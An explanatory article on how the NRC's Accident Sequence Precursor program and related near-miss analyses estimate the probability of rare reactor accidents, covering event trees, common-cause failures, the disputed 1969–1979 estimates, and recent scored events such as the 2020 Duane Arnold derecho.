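# Accident precursor programs: estimating the probability of rare nuclear and aviation disasters from near misses

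## What a precursor is and how it yields a probability

An accident precursor is an event or condition that did no serious harm but would have led to an accident if certain further failures had occurred. Precursor programs collect such events and use them to estimate how likely the accident is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run one, the Accident Sequence Precursor program, since 1979. Airlines and aviation authorities do related work on near misses. Serious accidents in both industries are so infrequent that they leave very little data to learn from, a difficulty Tamuz (2004) describes in *Understanding Accident Precursors*.

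### Why counting accidents is not enough

If an industry has operated for n years without an accident, its record puts an upper limit on the accident rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate r per year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/n, because a clean record would be even less likely at a higher rate.

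For reactors, the natural unit of exposure (the amount of activity in which events could have occurred) is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year. A hundred reactors that run for ten years without an accident give 1,000 reactor-years, which puts the upper limit at 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have an accident every three or four years on average, so ten years without one only just rules out a rate that most people would find intolerable. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 300 years for a hundred reactors, which is longer than any of them would last.

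In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, an early analysis for the NRC, Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) wrote that with something like 50,000 reactor-years of experience, one could estimate the rate of severe events by counting them and dividing by the reactor-years. Nobody had that much experience, but there were many reports of smaller events. No US power reactor suffered core damage in 1980 or 1981, yet operators submitted about 8,400 reports for those years, and 58 of the events in them qualified as precursors.

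### From a disturbance to a damaged core

The NRC program estimates the probability of core damage, meaning overheating that damages a reactor's fuel. Fuel still produces heat after a reactor shuts down, so water must keep carrying the heat away, and most of the pumps that move the water need electricity. A loss of outside power is thus an initiating event, a disturbance that safety systems must respond to. Initiating events range from routine to rare. Cottrell and colleagues estimate about six sudden reactor shutdowns per reactor-year and about one large loss of coolant per 10,000 reactor-years.

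A barrier is anything that can stop an initiating event from becoming an accident, whether equipment, a procedure or a person's action. On 6 February 1996, transformer faults during a storm cut off outside power to the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina, and one of the plant's two emergency diesel generators supplied no power for the first 2 hours and 25 minutes. The core was not damaged. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the event with a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 2 in 1,000. The CCDP is the probability that core damage would have followed, given the initiating event that occurred and the equipment that had failed.

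An analyst calculates this number with an event tree, a diagram that starts from the initiating event and branches at each barrier according to whether it works or fails. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get that path's probability, then adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage to get the CCDP. Barriers that failed in the real event count as failed, apart from some chance that the crew would have restored them in time. The analyst assigns barriers that worked their ordinary failure probability, because they might have failed on another day. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines such event trees for a whole plant with failure probabilities for its equipment and staff to estimate how often accidents will happen.

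A precursor need not include an initiating event. It can be a degraded condition, a period in which safety equipment would not have worked, whether or not it was needed, such as a month when a pump was broken but nobody needed it. Its score is the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the time the condition lasted. In one of Cottrell and colleagues' examples, a fault in a voltage-sensing circuit, which they treated as a failure of emergency power, lasted 7.5 hours. They estimated that lasting losses of outside power occur 0.0275 times per reactor-year, so the chance of one in those hours was 2.4 in 100,000. The chance that the remaining protections would then have failed too was about 3 in 100. The product is 7 in 10 million. The analysts then subtracted the risk of core damage in those hours without the fault, which was too small to change the result.

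Definitions of "precursor" vary. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, describes a precursor as a situation with some of the ingredients of a worse one, and reserves "near miss" for cases in which little was missing, such as a driver who runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody. The NRC counts events that score at least 1 in a million, with an exception for some routine shutdowns. The 7.5-hour fault would not qualify under that rule today. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), a high threshold can miss dangerous events that nobody anticipated, while a low one can overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

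### The basic formula

Once each type of precursor has a probability attached, the accident rate follows:

accident rate = (f₁ × p₁) + (f₂ × p₂) + (f₃ × p₃) + …

Here f is the yearly frequency of a type of precursor, and p is the probability that a precursor of that type leads to the accident. Each path to the accident must be counted only once, or the sum will be too high.

Analysts estimate the frequencies by counting recorded events and dividing by the exposure. US law requires reactor operators to send the NRC a licensee event report (LER) after specified events, so the program's count is unusually good, though imperfect. In the early 1980s the rules did not generally require a report when a plant lost its main supply of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor in normal running, even though some plants lost it more than once a year. Cottrell and colleagues therefore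 had to estimate how often this happened.

The probabilities come from a model, because in nearly every recorded case no accident followed, and the records alone cannot show how close one was. The model does use records to estimate its inputs. One input is the probability that auxiliary feedwater, the backup that supplies cooling water when the main feedwater stops, will fail. Cottrell and colleagues found eight failures of this system in 288 reactor-years. They weighted each failure by the chance that the crew could not have restored the system in time, with weights from 0.04 to 0.58, which gave the equivalent of 2.14 failures. They estimated that plants had called on the system 7,862 times, mostly in tests. Dividing 2.14 by 7,862 gives a failure probability of 2.7 in 10,000.

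That figure depends heavily on engineers' opinions about what a crew could have repaired under stress, because those opinions determine the weights. Without the weights, the figure would be nearly four times as high. One of the eight failures took place at Three Mile Island in March 1979, at the start of the accident that partly melted the reactor's core. It counted as 0.12 of a failure because the crew could apparently have restored the flow from the control room.

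Even the model's end point is partly a convention. Cottrell and colleagues assumed core damage whenever a minimum set of cooling equipment was not working. They acknowledged that actual damage was less likely than the loss of that equipment, and a melted core less likely still, but the differences were very hard to quantify.

### Two backups, with and without a shared cause

A small example shows the whole calculation. A plant has an initiating event once in ten years. It has two backups, either of which is enough to prevent an accident, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the backups are independent, the accident rate is

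0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per year.

Now suppose that one failure in ten of the first backup also disables the second. Perhaps the same technician serviced both, or both draw on the same fuel tank. This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several barriers together for one reason, and it makes it wrong to multiply their separate failure probabilities. When the first backup fails, the second is now lost for the shared reason in 10% of cases, and in the other 90% it still fails one time in a hundred by itself. Its failure probability, given that the first has failed, is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.109. The accident rate becomes

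0.1 × 0.01 × 0.109 = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,200 per year.

The answer has risen almost elevenfold, although the first backup is exactly as reliable as before. The event tree has three paths:

| First backup | Second backup | Result | Yearly rate, independent | Yearly rate, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Fails | Works | Safe | 0.00099 | 0.00089 |
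| Fails | Fails | Accident | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

Cottrell and colleagues used the same arithmetic for paired equipment. If each of two identical backups fails with probability A, and a fraction β of those failures is shared, both fail with probability (1 − β)A² + βA. With A at 0.01 and β at 0.1, this is 0.00109, the figure implied above. Shared failures, the βA term, account for more than nine-tenths of it. Making the second backup ten times more reliable would therefore cut the accident rate by only about 7%, compared with a factor of ten if the backups failed independently.

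The estimate therefore depends on β, which is hard to know in advance, but precursor records can help. The National Academy of Engineering notes that a PRA may wrongly treat two failures as independent, and that if they are linked, precursors involving both will occur more often than the model predicts. In the example, 50 recorded failures of the first backup should include an average of about 0.5 failures of the second if the backups are independent, and five or six if they share a cause. An analyst could see that difference long before any accident. But a hundred such plants would together have only ten initiating events a year, and the first backup would fail in one of them about once a decade, so most of the evidence would have to come from routine tests.

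When there is little evidence, the analyst's assumption about shared causes can determine the score. In 2017 an emergency diesel generator at the Vogtle 2 reactor in Georgia was found to have had one of its two power supplies dead for 34 days, then both for about 15 days. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives the condition a ΔCDP of 8 in 100,000, the highest of the eight events that the program analyzed itself for that report. Most of that score comes from the possibility that the same fault could have affected the power supplies of other generators, which did not happen.

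### Ranking, trends and absolute probability

People use precursors for three purposes, and these differ a great deal in how much they ask of the data.

The first is ranking events, so that engineers and regulators focus on the most serious ones. In the two-backup plant with independent backups, an initiating event with both backups working scores 1 in 10,000, while one in which the first backup failed scores 1 in 100. The second event deserves more attention, and still would if every probability in the model were three times too low. Errors that affect all events alike may not change the ranking, but it goes wrong when the model misjudges one kind of barrier or leaves out one kind of accident. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, adds that a program should also rank types of precursor by how often they occur. Frequent types point to weak spots in plants, and high-scoring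 types point to places with little protection left.

Following trends means asking whether precursors are becoming more or less common for the same exposure. There are enough precursors for ordinary statistics. The NRC recorded 149 from 2008 to 2017 and found that their rate had fallen over that decade. Such comparisons require the rules for reporting and selecting events to stay the same. In the NRC program, the rules and the models changed so often that Sattison considered it inappropriate to infer an overall trend in risk from the program's reports up to 1997. Counts also don't measure severity. Cottrell and colleagues found about as many precursors per reactor-year in 1980–81 as in 1969–79, but the later ones were much less severe.

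The most ambitious use is to estimate an absolute probability, which is what the formula is meant to produce. Cottrell and colleagues estimated 1.6 severe core damage events per 10,000 reactor-years for 1980–81, compared with a revised 23 per 10,000 for the decade before. They warned that the uncertainty was large and that readers should take the fourteenfold drop only as a sign of a downward trend. The program's reports for 1984 to 1986 gave no such average. The NRC later added up each year's scores into an index, and for a time its staff compared the index with the core damage frequencies from PRAs. They had stopped by the 2017 report because such comparisons were "widely deemed to be inappropriate".

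An absolute estimate needs a complete list of the paths to the accident, sound probabilities for barriers that have rarely or never failed together, and an accurate count of the exposure. An error in any of these directly affects the estimate, and the estimate is very hard to check. By the 3/n rule, reactors would have to accumulate about 19,000 reactor-years without an accident before their record alone would be enough to reject an estimate of 1.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year as too high.

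## The first count of US reactor precursors, 1969–1979

The precursor program grew out of a review of the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in 1975. The study, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first PRA of commercial nuclear plants. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The NRC then asked an outside group, the Lewis Committee, to examine the study. In 1978 the committee recommended making more use of operating experience and analyzing precursors as they occurred, using the kind of analysis in WASH-1400. It thought that accident sequences nobody had yet identified might add a little to the risk.

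On 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island 2 reactor in Pennsylvania lost its main feedwater. A relief valve opened to release excess pressure from the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The crew misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. The NRC ordered a precursor study that June, and work began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee within days.

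### The warning from Davis-Besse

Much the same thing had already happened at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, in Ohio. On 24 September 1977 a false signal closed a feedwater valve. The water level in a steam generator fell, and the relief valve opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. The crew cut back the emergency water supply, as the Three Mile Island crew would do 18 months later. But the reactor was running at low power, and the crew found and isolated the open valve after about 20 minutes.

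The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both looked into the Davis-Besse event. Neither had told the companies running similar reactors what their crews should do if it happened again.

The event did not stand out in the first precursor count either. At a February 1983 meeting of a subcommittee of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an NRC staff member complained that the analysts had given it a low probability of core damage, although it resembled Three Mile Island (ACRS 1983). One of the analysts replied that the plant's report had contained too little information about the crew cutting back the water.

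The NRC now lists the event at 1 in 1,000, the lowest score it calls significant. More than twenty events from before Three Mile Island score higher on the same list, so ranking by score would not have singled this one out, even if the program had existed in 1977. The useful details were that a valve could stick and that the crew had responded in the wrong way.

### From 19,400 reports to 52 significant events

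The first results came out in June 1982 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1969–1979*, by Minarick and Kukielka (1982). Both authors worked for Science Applications, a contractor to Oak Ridge.

The team started with summaries of about 19,400 event reports. They picked out 529 for detailed review, mostly because a safety system had failed, two or more things had failed at once, or safety equipment had been needed. They compared each event with the plant's design documents and kept 169 as precursors. A precursor had to involve the complete failure of a protective function, damage to more than one function, or an unusual initiating event such as a total loss of outside power. Fifty-two of the 169 had a probability of core damage of roughly 1 in 1,000 or more, and the team called these significant. About 38% of the significant events involved human error.

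The selection depended on judgment, and the team missed some events. When they reread a tenth of the summaries, they found four more possible precursors, and so estimated that they had caught 83% of the total. They later came across another, at the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin, in which the water had fallen below the top of the core.

To score the precursors, the analysts needed event trees. Few plants had a PRA of their own, so they drew standard trees for the two kinds of US reactor, one that boils water in the core and one that keeps it under pressure. According to Sattison, each set started from four initiating events:

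- a loss of main feedwater
- a loss of outside power
- a small leak of reactor coolant
- a break in a steam line

The first two were the most likely serious disturbances. The others were rarer, but together they required many of the remaining safety systems. The analysts matched each precursor to the tree that fitted it best and drew special trees for the few that fitted none. For example, they put a broken pump in the tree for the initiating event most likely to require it.

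Each failure received a rough weight based on how easily it could be fixed: 0.1 if the crew could easily have fixed it from the control room, 0.5 if someone could have fixed it at the equipment itself, and 1 otherwise. For auxiliary feedwater, the weights of the eight failures added up to 6.1, and dividing by an estimated 5,624 demands gave a failure probability of 1.1 in 1,000. Cottrell and colleagues later calculated a figure a quarter as large because they used smaller weights and more demands.

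### The estimate and the three events behind it

Minarick and Kukielka estimated that severe core damage had occurred at a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The upper figure is the sum of the scores of the 52 significant events, about 1.94, divided by the 432 reactor-years that US plants had run in the period.

Three events account for about 1.64 of the 1.94. Three Mile Island counts as 1 because its core was damaged, so it makes up about half of the estimate.

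The next largest contribution, 0.39, comes from a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the seal where cables passed through a wall. The fire burned control cables for two reactors, one of which lost all its emergency core cooling systems. The crew used pumps meant for other purposes to keep the core covered with water.

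Rancho Seco in California adds 0.25. On 20 March 1978 a power supply for some of the plant's instruments failed, which led to the loss of main feedwater. The instruments that still worked wrongly showed that a steam generator held enough water, so the operators were slow to start the backup feedwater and the steam generator boiled dry.

The other 49 significant events together contributed only 0.3. Although the estimate drew on 19,400 reports, it therefore depended mainly on one accident and on two judgments about how close other plants had come to core damage.

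The precursor study plotted its estimate next to those of earlier risk studies. It was 30 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure, although WASH-1400 counted only core melts and the precursor study counted any severe core damage. The size of the gap was uncertain, because one accident in 432 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 0.06 to 13 per 1,000 reactor-years. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center responsible for the study, wrote in its preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

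### How close was Browns Ferry?

The nuclear industry thought the scores were much too high. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had set up after Three Mile Island, reassessed the 52 significant events in September 1982, often using details missing from the original event reports. A few months later, Science Applications asked six of its own risk analysts to review the work of its two employees. Their report, *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), lists INPO's scores alongside the originals.

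INPO's estimates were lower than the original ones in every case but one. INPO put Browns Ferry below 4 in 1,000, about a hundred times lower than the original estimate, and Rancho Seco below 4 in 10,000, about seven hundred times lower.

For Browns Ferry, both sides used much the same event tree. They disagreed about the numbers on its branches:

| What had to go wrong | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
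|---|---|---|
| No adequate water supply while the reactor was at high pressure | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Crew unable to lower the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| No water supply at low pressure | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first line alone accounts for a factor of twenty. Minarick and Kukielka treated the high-pressure supply as lost because the fire had disabled the systems designed to provide it. But a small pump that normally serves the control rods kept running throughout and delivered about 100 gallons a minute. Basin and colleagues cite a calculation that about 218 gallons a minute, 40 minutes after shutdown, would have kept the core covered. The crew could have raised the pump's output to about 225 gallons a minute by opening one valve.

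The crew never opened the valve, so the disagreement is about how much credit to give for an action that was available but not taken. They had another way of cooling the core and may not have needed the valve, so leaving it shut does not prove that they would have overlooked it in an emergency. A probability of 1.0 seems too high, but INPO's 0.05 requires considerable confidence in people who were working through a fire with failing instruments and controls.

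INPO also argued that the study exaggerated how often safety systems fail, and the program's later estimates moved closer to INPO's. INPO estimated the failure probability of auxiliary feedwater at about 2 in 10,000, and the program adopted 2.7 in 10,000 in 1984. For the system that lowers the pressure in boiling-water reactors, the failure probability was 27 in 1,000 in the first study, 3 in 1,000 in INPO's estimate, and 6.7 in 1,000 in the program's revised estimate.

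Basin and colleagues do not give an overall accident rate from INPO, but INPO's scores allow a rough comparison with the original ones. INPO's upper limits add up to about 0.03, leaving out Three Mile Island and four events that INPO did not reassess. The original scores for all the events except Three Mile Island add up to 0.94. Over 432 reactor-years, these totals give rates of about 0.07 and 2.2 per 1,000 reactor-years, a difference of about thirty times between two groups of engineers assessing almost the same events.

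### Counting failures twice

INPO questioned adding actual failures to the probabilities of failures that had not happened, and the NRC staff thought that counting Three Mile Island as 1 biased the result.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 initiating events and two of them end in an accident. An analyst estimates that such events have a 2% chance of causing an accident. If the two accidents count as 1 each and the other 98 events count as 0.02 each, the total is 2 + 1.96 = 3.96, nearly twice the number of accidents that occurred. The total is too high because the analyst counts the two accidents directly and then uses them again to set the probability for the other 98 events. The NRC staff member proposed one remedy, which is to give the accidents a calculated probability like any other event.

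The same thing can happen at every branch of an event tree, so the excess can multiply. Early work for the report suggested that this could have inflated its estimate threefold if the failures that coincided in the recorded events were unrelated. This is why the report gives a range from 1.7 to 4.5. If one failure helped to cause another, or both had a shared cause, it was right to count them together and the true figure would be nearer 4.5.

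Sattison gives a single figure of 2.3 per 1,000 for the same years. This is the revised estimate Cottrell and colleagues quoted in 1984, after recalculating 1969–1979 with the method they used for 1980–81. It happens to equal one accident in 432 reactor-years.

Basin and colleagues at Science Applications, who reviewed the study, found the screening reasonable and thought the scores good enough for ranking events and deciding which deserved attention. They did not accept the accident rate as an absolute estimate, because the analysts had applied average failure rates to plants that differed greatly. An NRC study had found that the estimated reliability of auxiliary feedwater varied by as much as a factor of a hundred from plant to plant. The reviewers recommended treating the rate as an index that could be compared with rates calculated in the same way for later periods, but not with the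 results of PRAs.

Even the ranking was uncertain. Rancho Seco was third on the original list and sixteenth on INPO's. Basin and colleagues acknowledged that another scoring scheme might give a different, equally valid ranking.

### Plants change after each event

Even an accurate estimate for the 1970s might not have applied to the 1980s, because owners repair their plants after something goes wrong. Browns Ferry got better fire protection after its fire, and Rancho Seco got more reliable instruments. After the Haddam Neck plant in Connecticut lost outside power in an ice storm, its owners modified a backup pump so that it no longer depended on that power. Basin and colleagues concluded that failure rates from 1969–79 might have little relevance to equipment that had changed so much. They also concluded that nobody should use the overall rate to predict the future, though Minarick and Kukielka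 had not claimed that it could.

How much a repair lowers the rate of events depends on how many other faults remain. If plants have only a few serious weaknesses, and each is fixed after it causes an event, the rate will fall quickly. If they have hundreds, fixing the ones that have caused events makes little difference, and the old rate remains a reasonable estimate for some time.

It also depends on whether the lesson reaches other plants. In April 1974, clogged strainers cut the flow to auxiliary feedwater pumps at Point Beach in Wisconsin. Nineteen months later, strainers clogged on the auxiliary feedwater pumps at Kewaunee, in the same state. Both plants eventually removed the strainers. The Three Mile Island accident similarly followed the Davis-Besse event by 18 months. In both cases, people had the information needed to prevent the second event, but it did not lead to action in time.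 The objection about repairs is therefore much stronger for the years after 1979, when the NRC ordered changes at all plants, than for earlier years.

Cottrell and colleagues found a fourteenfold drop for 1980–81, to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, which seemed to confirm this. They attributed the milder precursors to somewhat more reliable systems, extra means of cooling the core, and fewer cases in which one failure led to another.

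The estimate for 1980–81, however, covered only 135.6 reactor-years of US plant operation. A single accident in that time, counted as 1, would have added 74 per 10,000 reactor-years and made the estimate almost fifty times higher. In response to some of the criticism, the study also used more information about individual plants and tested how far double counting might have inflated the result. One correction lowered the estimate to 1.1 per 10,000, and another, which assumed that all the failures were independent, lowered it to 0.43 per 10,000.

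### The later record

No US power reactor has suffered core damage in the more than four decades since then, so one can ask how surprising that record would be if each estimate had continued to apply.

The calculation requires the number of reactor-years since the end of 1979. Cottrell and colleagues give 135.6 reactor-years for the first two years, an average of 68 reactors. By the mid-1990s there were more than 100, according to Sattison. An assumed average of 90 reactors from 1980 to mid-2024 gives about 4,000 reactor-years, and the conclusions don't depend on a more precise figure. With n at 4,000, the probability of no accidents at each rate r is e^(−rn).

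| Estimate | Rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 4,000 reactor-years | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–79, upper end | 4.5 in 1,000 | 18 | 1 in 66 million |
| 1969–79, revised | 2.3 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1969–79, lower end | 1.7 in 1,000 | 6.8 | 1 in 900 |
| 1980–81 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0.64 | 53% |

The accident rates estimated for the 1970s clearly did not continue. Even with half as many reactor-years, the lowest of those rates would give only a 3% chance of no accidents. The 1980–81 estimate is easily consistent with the record, but so is the much lower WASH-1400 rate for core melting, which would give an 82% chance of no accidents. We can't tell from the record which of the two is closer to the truth.

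The first estimate still fits the record for 1969–79. At 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, one would expect 0.7 to 1.9 accidents in the period's 432 reactor-years, and there was one. If the 1980–81 rate had applied throughout, the chance of any accident would have been about 7%. That is some evidence, though not strong, that reactors were more dangerous in the 1970s than in 1980–81.

The match between one accident and the first estimate is also weak evidence for the estimate, because Three Mile Island was itself half of it. A fairer test would leave that accident out, and the result would then depend mostly on the scores for Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. Those scores describe what might have happened on two days in 1975 and 1978. The accident-free years since Three Mile Island come from plants with different equipment, procedures and training, so they provide very little evidence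 about whether the original analysts or INPO judged those two days correctly.

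## How the NRC scores a reactor event today

The NRC now uses a separate risk model for each plant, called a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model, instead of the few standard event trees in the 1982 report. Each model accounts for features such as how many emergency diesel generators the plant has and whether it can draw power from a neighboring reactor. The scores still depend on judgments about what a crew would have done, as they did for the Browns Ferry fire.

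### From report to score

The process usually starts with a licensee event report. Operators sent in 165 of these in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor to the NRC, reads all the reports except those about security. As the NRC's program description explains, the laboratory's reviewers look for:

- a sudden shutdown with complications, such as a loss of power to safety equipment
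- an initiating event that could lead to core damage, such as a loss of outside power
- a failure in a safety system, even if a duplicate was still working
- an operator's own estimate that the event scored at least 1 in a million

They can also pick any event that they judge from experience could have led to core damage. They screened out 141 of the 165 reports in 2024, leaving 24 for the NRC's analysts.

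Some of those 24 needed no calculation. In November 2023, workers at Dresden 2 in Illinois found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. An engineering study later concluded that the system would have worked anyway, so the NRC dropped the case. A quick calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough to rule out other events.

If inspectors have traced a fault to a failing by the operator, the analyst can often use the inspectors' risk estimate. The program does its own analysis if the reactor shut down suddenly or the operator was not at fault. It also does its own if the inspectors left out other equipment that was out of service at the same time, because they usually assess one failing at a time.

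For a detailed analysis, the analyst changes the plant's SPAR model to match the event and first runs it assuming that the crew repairs nothing. Next, the analyst considers whether the crew could have fixed the equipment or made up for its loss by other means, and studies the paths that contribute most to the result. The analyst then corrects the model where it is unrealistic and runs it again.

A second analyst and a manager check every evaluation. If the event is a precursor, the operator then has 30 days to comment and supply missing details before the NRC settles on a score, whereas INPO's objections in 1982 came after publication.

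### Calculating the two scores

To calculate the CCDP of an initiating event, the analyst sets that event's probability to 1 in the model and the probability of every other initiating event to 0.

The ΔCDP of a degraded condition is approximately:

ΔCDP ≈ (core damage rate with the equipment out of service − normal core damage rate) × duration

The approximation works because the probabilities are small. The duration includes the time before anyone noticed the fault. For instance, a diesel generator that fails a monthly test may have been inoperable since the previous test.

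A fault at Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland shows how the formula works. In July 2024 a failed transformer would have stopped one of the plant's emergency diesel generators from supplying power. The fault lasted nine days, and the NRC calculated a ΔCDP of 1 in 10 million. The extra core damage rate was therefore

0.0000001 ÷ (9/365) = 0.000004, or about 4 in a million per year.

If the same generator had been out of service for 94 days, the score would have been

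0.000004 × (94/365) = 0.000001, or about 1 in a million.

That is just enough to count as a precursor. The actual fault would not have counted even with a higher score, because the plant's license allows a generator to be out of service for up to 14 days and the program excludes outages within such limits.

Similar outages have different scores at different plants. In 2024, generators were out of service for 96 days at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania and 93 days at North Anna in Virginia, and both outages scored between 1 and 10 in a million. At D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan, a generator was unreliable for 63 days, and the score was below 1 in a million.

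Overlapping faults add much more to an event's score than their duration suggests. Suppose one generator is out of service for 30 days, and workers take the other out for maintenance for five of those days. Suppose also that the core damage rate rises by 4 in a million per year with one generator out, and by a hundred times as much with both out. The 25 days with one generator out add 0.3 in a million to the score, and the five days with both out add 5.5 in a million, or 95% of the total.

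The program can miss such overlaps because analysts search at most a year of the plant's other reports, and operators do not usually have to report the failure of one of several duplicate pumps or generators. Analysts get some of the missing information from inspection reports and conversations with NRC regional staff.

### Thresholds and inspection colors

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page sets out the program's thresholds alongside the colors that inspectors use for their findings:

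| CCDP or ΔCDP | Program's term | Inspection color |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not a precursor | Green |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red |

When the program adopts an inspection result, it records the color instead of a number, so a White finding could mean a risk of anywhere from 1 to 10 in a million.

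The NRC also uses inspection findings in its yearly rating of each reactor. NucNet reports that for 2025 the NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top category and five in the second. The five still had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. The most recent one in its 2024 list is from 2002, when Davis-Besse had a badly corroded reactor vessel, among other faults.

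For initiating events, the threshold can be higher than 1 in a million. The NRC calculates the score a plant would get if all its safety equipment worked but it lost, and could not restore, both its main feedwater and its condenser, which turns used steam back into water. If that score is above 1 in a million, it becomes the plant's threshold. This rule has kept routine shutdowns out of the count since 1988.

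On 24 July 2024, South Texas 1 lost outside power and shut down, and its diesel generators and auxiliary feedwater pumps started. The NRC scored the event at 4 in a million and counted it as a precursor.

On 21 March, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire. The reactor shut down, and the fire damaged a second transformer, so half of the safety equipment ran on a diesel generator. The feedwater controls also failed to adjust automatically, so too much water flowed into the steam generators. This cooled the reactor and lowered its pressure enough to trigger the emergency cooling signal. The pressure recovered before any emergency water went in, and the fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes. The event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor.

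The rule is a sensible way to find events that were unusually serious for a particular plant. It is less suitable for comparing plants or adding up risk, because the plants where an ordinary shutdown is most dangerous have the highest thresholds. At Waterford, a broken generator counts at a risk of 1 in a million, but a shutdown more than ten times as risky may not count.

### The 2020 storm at Duane Arnold

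Only two precursors from 2015 to 2024 reached the threshold for important precursors, and both began with a loss of outside power. One occurred on 10 August 2020 at Duane Arnold, a single-reactor plant in Iowa. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) gives it a CCDP of 8 in 10,000.

The storm was a derecho, a band of severe thunderstorms with very high winds. Gusts at the plant exceeded 100 miles per hour. Disturbances on the grid started the plant's two emergency diesel generators at 12:35, and by 12:49 the wind had knocked out all six sources of outside power. The reactor shut down, the generators took over, and a pump driven by steam from the reactor kept the core covered with water.

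That night, storm debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply. The flow fell from 1,100 to 800 gallons a minute, but the crew opened a bypass and the generator kept running. Outside power to the safety equipment returned about 25 hours after the plant lost it.

The analyst treated the loss of outside power and the clogged strainer as certain in the model. The analyst also assumed no chance of restoring outside power within 12 hours, because the storm had damaged the lines too badly. Both generators had worked, so the analyst kept their usual probability of failing, adjusted for the debris.

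In the most likely path to core damage, both generators fail, and so do the two steam-driven pumps that can supply the reactor at high pressure. This path has a probability of 2.3 in 10,000 and makes up 35% of the score. If the crew mistakenly let the water level rise too high, water could flood the turbines that drive both pumps and disable them. The analyst put the chance of this at 2 in 100. If flooding accounts for most of the pump failures, the chance of losing both generators is about 1 in 100, since 0.01 × 0.02 is 2 in 10,000.

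At least two-thirds of the total score comes from paths in which both generators fail. Duane Arnold was especially vulnerable to this because it had only two safety generators and no second reactor to draw power from.

The score would have been about ten times higher without FLEX equipment, the portable generators and pumps that plants keep for a long loss of power. Nobody had good data on how reliable this equipment was. Early figures suggested portable diesel generators were three to ten times as likely to fail to start as permanent ones. The analyst assumed FLEX equipment was three times as likely to fail, and used provisional figures for the chance that the crew would make a mistake using it.

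The analysis includes nine tests of how the result depends on such assumptions. These are the main ones:

| Assumption | CCDP |
|---|---|
| As published | 8 in 10,000 |
| No FLEX equipment | 78 in 10,000 |
| Mistakes with FLEX equipment five times as likely | 19 in 10,000 |
| FLEX equipment no help if only the second steam-driven pump works | 17 in 10,000 |
| One generator twice as likely to stop because of unfiltered water | 15 in 10,000 |
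| FLEX equipment ten times as likely to fail as permanent equipment | 12 in 10,000 |
| Outside power needed within 72 hours | 11 in 10,000 |
| Mistakes with FLEX equipment one-fifth as likely | 6 in 10,000 |

In six of the nine tests, the storm scored high enough to be a significant precursor. Without FLEX equipment, its score would have been higher than the 60 in 10,000 for the 2002 Davis-Besse event. The storm stayed far above the ordinary precursor threshold in every test, so the conclusion that it was serious is much more secure than its exact score.

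A high score does not mean that anyone did anything wrong. In its slides for the *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, the NRC noted that the emergency systems had remained functional and that inspectors had found no violations. The plant's owner said in slides published by the NRC that the plant had operated as designed. Without a failing by the operator, the event would not have received an inspection color, so the precursor program recorded a risk that the inspection system was not designed to score.

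Duane Arnold did not restart before its planned closure that October because the owner could not repair the cooling towers in time (World Nuclear News, *Iowa reactor to remain offline until closure date*). The NRC (2021) put the analysis's main conclusions in an information notice, which is how it usually passes lessons on to other plants.

### Results for 2024

Eight of the 24 event reports that analysts examined in 2024 led to nine precursors, because a fault in a generator that served two reactors at Susquehanna counted twice. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding instead of an event report. It was a diesel generator failure at Waterford in October, seven months after the fire. The scores for that failure and for a faulty relief valve at South Texas 1 were still preliminary when the NRC published its report.

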